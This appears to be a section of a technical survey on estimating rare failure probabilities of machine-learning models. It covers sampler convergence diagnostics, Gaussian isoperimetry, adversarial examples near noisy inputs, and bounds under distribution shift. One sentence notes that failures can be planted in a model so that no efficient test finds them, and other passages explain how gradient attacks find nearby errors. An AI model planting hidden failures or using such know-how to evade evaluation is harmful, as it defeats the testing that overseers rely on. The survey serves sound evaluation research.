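The bound on the error in F compares two distributions at one moment, however a sampler produced them, so it applies to discrete Langevin steps whenever a theorem limits their χ². However, the bias of unadjusted Langevin steps keeps their χ² above zero. Chewi and colleagues prove that, under a log-Sobolev inequality, the remaining divergence is at most of order d times the step size h, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the energy. Their guarantee requires a number of steps that grows as d divided by the permitted divergence. For d = 100 and a divergence of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, that is of order 4 × 10¹¹ steps, while naive sampling needs about 4 × 10⁹ independent draws to estimate μ(F) = 10⁻⁹ with 50% relative error.

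The real bias can be much smaller than these guarantees allow. For a standard Gaussian target, the χ² divergence that remains is about dh²/8, so a step size of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ would be small enough in 100 dimensions. Converting χ² into an error bound for one region can make the bound looser still. In the one-dimensional example with h = 0.01, unadjusted steps overestimate the probability of exceeding 5 by about 7%, while the bound allows an error of 660%.

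MALA leaves μ unchanged, so both the ceiling and the exponential decay apply to it, though the decay depends on the gap of MALA's transition rule instead of m. The ceiling does not apply to unadjusted steps. Oberman does not develop the local relaxation rate for MALA.

Matsui Smola notes that if MALA starts at a fixed point where it can reject a move, some probability remains at exactly that point after any number of steps. A continuous μ gives a single point no probability, so χ² stays infinite, which rules out any bound based on it. This is harmless in practice, since even with a 43% rejection probability, the chance of still being at the starting point after 100 steps is only 2 × 10⁻³⁷. Drawing the starting point from a suitable distribution avoids the problem.

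### Checks that pass while half the distribution is missing

Analysts usually judge convergence from the chains themselves, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic and an effective sample size calculated from correlations between successive draws. Matsui Smola ran both checks on a target made of two equally likely Gaussians in ten dimensions, with centres 16 standard deviations apart. Four MALA chains started near the same centre and took 20,000 steps each. In all 30 repetitions, every chain missed half of the distribution, yet the Gelman–Rubin statistic never exceeded 1.0023 (a common limit is 1.01) and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858 (a typical requirement is 200).

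The Gelman–Rubin statistic detects only disagreement between chains, so it misses an error they all share. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) found the same failure with an improved version of the statistic, which indicated convergence after 4,100 steps although none of the five chains had reached the second well.

Varied starting points help reveal separate wells, which is why *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends them, but they reveal only wells that some chain starts in or reaches. If some chains find the failing well and no chain crosses between wells, the share of chains in F reflects the choice of starting points, not μ(F). *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) warns that each chain can look well mixed while the chains together miss wells or give them the wrong weights.

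A test that uses the energy as well as the samples can reveal that the samples miss part of the distribution. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes four chains that passed the Gelman–Rubin check while stuck in one well. A test that also used the target density indicated that the samples missed 88% of the distribution. But such a test needs an independent estimate of the normalizing constant Z.

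Adding more checks of the usual kind cannot guarantee that a sampler has converged. Matsui Smola proves that for any finite list of averages, some distribution matches μ on all of them and still differs from it. For example, suppose μ gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.25 each. The probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20 have the same mean and variance. If F is the number 2, both checks pass even though the probability of F is 60% too low. The general proof uses the same idea, dividing the space into more regions than there are checks. It then constructs a sampler that converges to μ but passes every check at every step before it converges. That sampler is artificial, so the theorem shows that passing the checks does not by itself prove convergence, but it does not show that ordinary samplers usually fail this way.

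Matsui Smola also derives upper bounds on the remaining error that stay valid however often the analyst checks them. They limit the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in averages over a certain class of smooth functions. In tests on five regression problems, the simplest bound reached 0.057 with 16,384 independent chains and 65,536 independent draws from the target. A sampler that missed a region of mass 10⁻⁹ would change this discrepancy by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, far too little for such a bound to detect. The method also needs a trusted reference for μ, such as those independent draws, which the analyst usually lacks.

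## How near a very small failure region can be

Suppose a sampler has converged and correctly estimates that F has a mass of 10⁻⁹ under random noise, so about one in a billion noisy images is a failure. In high dimension, failures this rare can still be close to ordinary noisy images, and someone searching for one may need to change an image only slightly.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

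Let μ be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let F_r be the set of all points within distance r of F. Vladimir Sudakov, Boris Tsirelson and Christer Borell proved in the 1970s how fast F_r must grow. In the form given by Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*,

μ(F_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(F)) + r),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian is below t. In plain words, of all regions with a given mass, the half-space (everything beyond a flat boundary) keeps the greatest distance from the rest of the distribution.

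The numbers can be calculated from the half-space. If F contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds 6.0, its mass is 10⁻⁹. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, so they lie within 6.0 of F. For 99% of points, the first coordinate is above −2.3, so they lie within 8.3 of F. For any other region with the same mass, at least as large a share of points lies within any given distance, whatever the dimension. For noise with standard deviation σ, all distances are multiplied by σ.

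| Mass of F | Half of all points lie within | 99% of all points lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9 | 10.3 |

Making failures a thousand times rarer adds only one or two standard deviations to the distance. Doubling the distance from 6.0 to 12 standard deviations would require a failure region with probability 1.8 × 10⁻³³.

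A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 388 standard deviations. A distance of 6.0 standard deviations is 1.5% of that. If σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this distance is 0.6. A shift of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by about 0.0015, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

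Random noise rarely makes the short move into the failure region because it has no preferred direction, whereas a gradient points the right way. A random step of length 6.0 typically moves only 0.015 towards or away from a given flat boundary. Tit and colleagues cite earlier work in which the random noise needed to fool a network was larger than the adversarial change by a factor of order √d.

The inequality also covers the paper's uniform noise, because that noise is generated from Gaussian coordinates. The conversion multiplies distances by at most 0.80ε, where ε is the noise width. For MobileNetV2, with a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ at ε = 0.13, at least half of all noisy images therefore lie within 0.68 of a failing one, while a typical noise vector has a length of 29.

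A similar result holds for Gibbs distributions over parameters if the energy curves upward by at least m in every direction. If bad models have total probability 10⁻⁹, half of all trained models lie within 6.0/√(βm) of one. With a billion parameters and equal curvature in all directions, trained models are about 31,600/√(βm) from the minimum. Someone who fine-tunes a model to make it fail may therefore need to change its parameters very little.

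All these distances start from a typical draw, which is a noisy image. The clean image at the centre can be much further from F. In the 150,528-dimensional example, if F is everything outside a ball of radius 392 around the clean image, then F has a mass of about 10⁻⁹ and lies within 4.2 of half of the noisy images, but it is 392 from the clean image.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this geometry on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to predict which one. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on the inner sphere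 is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁷.

A gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The isoperimetric inequality for spheres implies that errors covering 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the sphere can be at most about 0.22 from a random point on average, so the network's errors were not unusually close.

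A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates, and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

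Suppose half of the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.3. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each half of the coordinates contributes half of the squared length, so the sum is 0.75 and the answer is correct. An error occurs only if the coordinates with weight 1.2 contribute at least 78% of the squared length, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²². But the nearest error is only 0.29 from a typical point, measured along the sphere.

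Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the average distances to the nearest error were close to the largest that the error rates allowed. This comparison covers only networks whose errors showed up in a million random samples. Errors are not inevitable, since the simpler network learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a near-perfect classifier for the same spheres. When a network makes no errors, F is empty and the inequality puts no limit on the distance.

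### Photographs with Gaussian noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the inequality to image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They drew 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and ran a 200-step gradient search for the error nearest to each version. When the error rate in noise, μ(F), is below one half, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ(F)). The measured distances were close to this limit for five models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Their failure regions therefore behaved much like half-spaces at error rates of around 1%, but nobody has checked this at 10⁻⁹.

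For the clean image, the same formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error if the boundary is flat. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then 0.23 from the image, while a typical noise vector for CIFAR-10 has length 5.54. For most test images the distance was close to this prediction, but no theorem guarantees it. An ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, which the model labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, so the frequency of one kind of failure can't be used to estimate how near another kind is.

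Training against small adversarial changes usually reduced errors in noise as well. On MNIST, however, it lowered accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 from 96.9% to 78.2%. Ford and colleagues still recommend testing proposed defences in noise, because several defences that later attacks defeated had also failed to improve accuracy in noise.

### Photographs without added noise

When μ is the distribution of photographs, it has no known formula, and the Gaussian inequality may not apply. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead measured from data how much error regions grow. They looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. Their method covers dense clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. Prescott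 and colleagues searched among half-spaces and found regions that grow much less. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Error region | Share of images in it | Share within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained against attacks | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Boxes, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Boxes, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% |

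An error rate of about 5% therefore doesn't mean that most photographs must be near an error. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples for these image collections. They also tested their method on a 784-dimensional Gaussian, where the answer is known. It estimated that a region with half the mass grows to 84.18%, close to the exact value of 84.13%.

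Failure regions can be farther from photographs than the limit allows, because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Prescott and colleagues extend the inequality to Gaussians that vary in this way, which multiplies the distances in the table of masses by the largest standard deviation in any direction. A half-space placed across that direction can be far from most images. Gilmer and colleagues had already found such a half-space for MNIST, with a mass of 1% and an average distance of 6.59. The errors of a network they trained had a mass of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3.

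But such a half-space may not resemble the errors of any real classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) points out that it can lie deep inside one class, where even a simple classifier would be right. The paper therefore considers only regions whose images people find hard to label. Label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who choose the assigned label, plus the share who choose the most popular alternative. If an image is labeled "cat", and 60% of people call it a cat and 35% a dog, its uncertainty is 0.75. This restriction made the estimated limit on robustness much lower, which suggests that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

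*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that isoperimetric explanations require a classifier to have some ordinary test error, and derives limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers with none. For photographs, a failure region with small probability mass can be far from typical inputs, but attacks on trained networks still find failures nearby.

### When the inputs change

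A small mass can also mislead when nobody is searching, because the inputs in deployment may differ from those in the test. Let ν be the deployment distribution. The ceiling that holds before a sampler has converged also holds here: if no input is more than M times as likely under ν as under μ, then

ν(F) ≤ M μ(F).

With M = 10⁴, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ can rise to 10⁻⁵. A service with a billion requests a day would then go from one failure a day to 10,000. The probability reaches this bound if deployment makes every failing input 10,000 times as common.

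Small changes in each token's probability multiply quickly in long inputs. If each token in a text of 30 independent tokens can become 36% more common, M is 10⁴. If each can become twice as common, M is 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion, and the bound exceeds 1.

If we know only an average of the density ratio, the bound is much weaker. For example, if the mean square of ν(x)/μ(x) under μ is 10⁴, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ν(F) ≤ √(10⁴ × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.3%. A distribution that concentrates its extra probability on F can reach this value.

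No bound based on μ(F) holds if deployment can produce inputs that the test distribution never produces. This explains why the failure probability rose so sharply in the MNIST experiment of Tit and colleagues when the noise widened from 0.15 to 0.18. Only a fraction (0.15/0.18)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁶², of the wider noise falls within the narrower range, so almost every image in the second test was impossible in the first.

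Sometimes a different argument still gives a bound when the density ratio has no maximum. If standard Gaussian noise keeps its shape but its centre moves by a distance δ, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that

ν(F) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(F)) + δ).

For μ(F) = 10⁻⁹, a shift of 1 raises the limit to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and a shift of 6.0 raises it to one half. The worst case is again a half-space.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This makes M finite, but M can still be enormous. If all texts of 33 tokens from their models' vocabulary are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵, and only an upper bound below this would show that no text causes a failure. They add that because a wide distribution contains many strange inputs, a catastrophe must be defined so strictly that a model could not cause one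 by accident.

Theoretical work has also shown that someone can plant failures in a model in such a way that no efficient test finds them.

### Why accidents still call for mass

For accidental failures under a known distribution, probability mass is the right quantity, because sensor noise isn't chosen to land in F. The distance to the nearest failure can't replace it. Suppose one failure region contains all points whose first coordinate exceeds 6.0, and another contains only those points whose next ten coordinates are also positive. Both regions come equally close to the clean image, but the second has 1/1,024 of the mass and so causes accidents 1/1,024 as often.

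Tit and colleagues point out that attacks can't measure the probability mass of a failure region either. An attack may miss failures, and it doesn't measure how likely the noise is to produce the ones it finds.

If an attacker draws each attempt independently from μ, the mass μ(F) limits their chance of success. With μ(F) = 10⁻⁹, a million attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure. This limit no longer applies once the attacker can use the model's answers to choose the next attempt.
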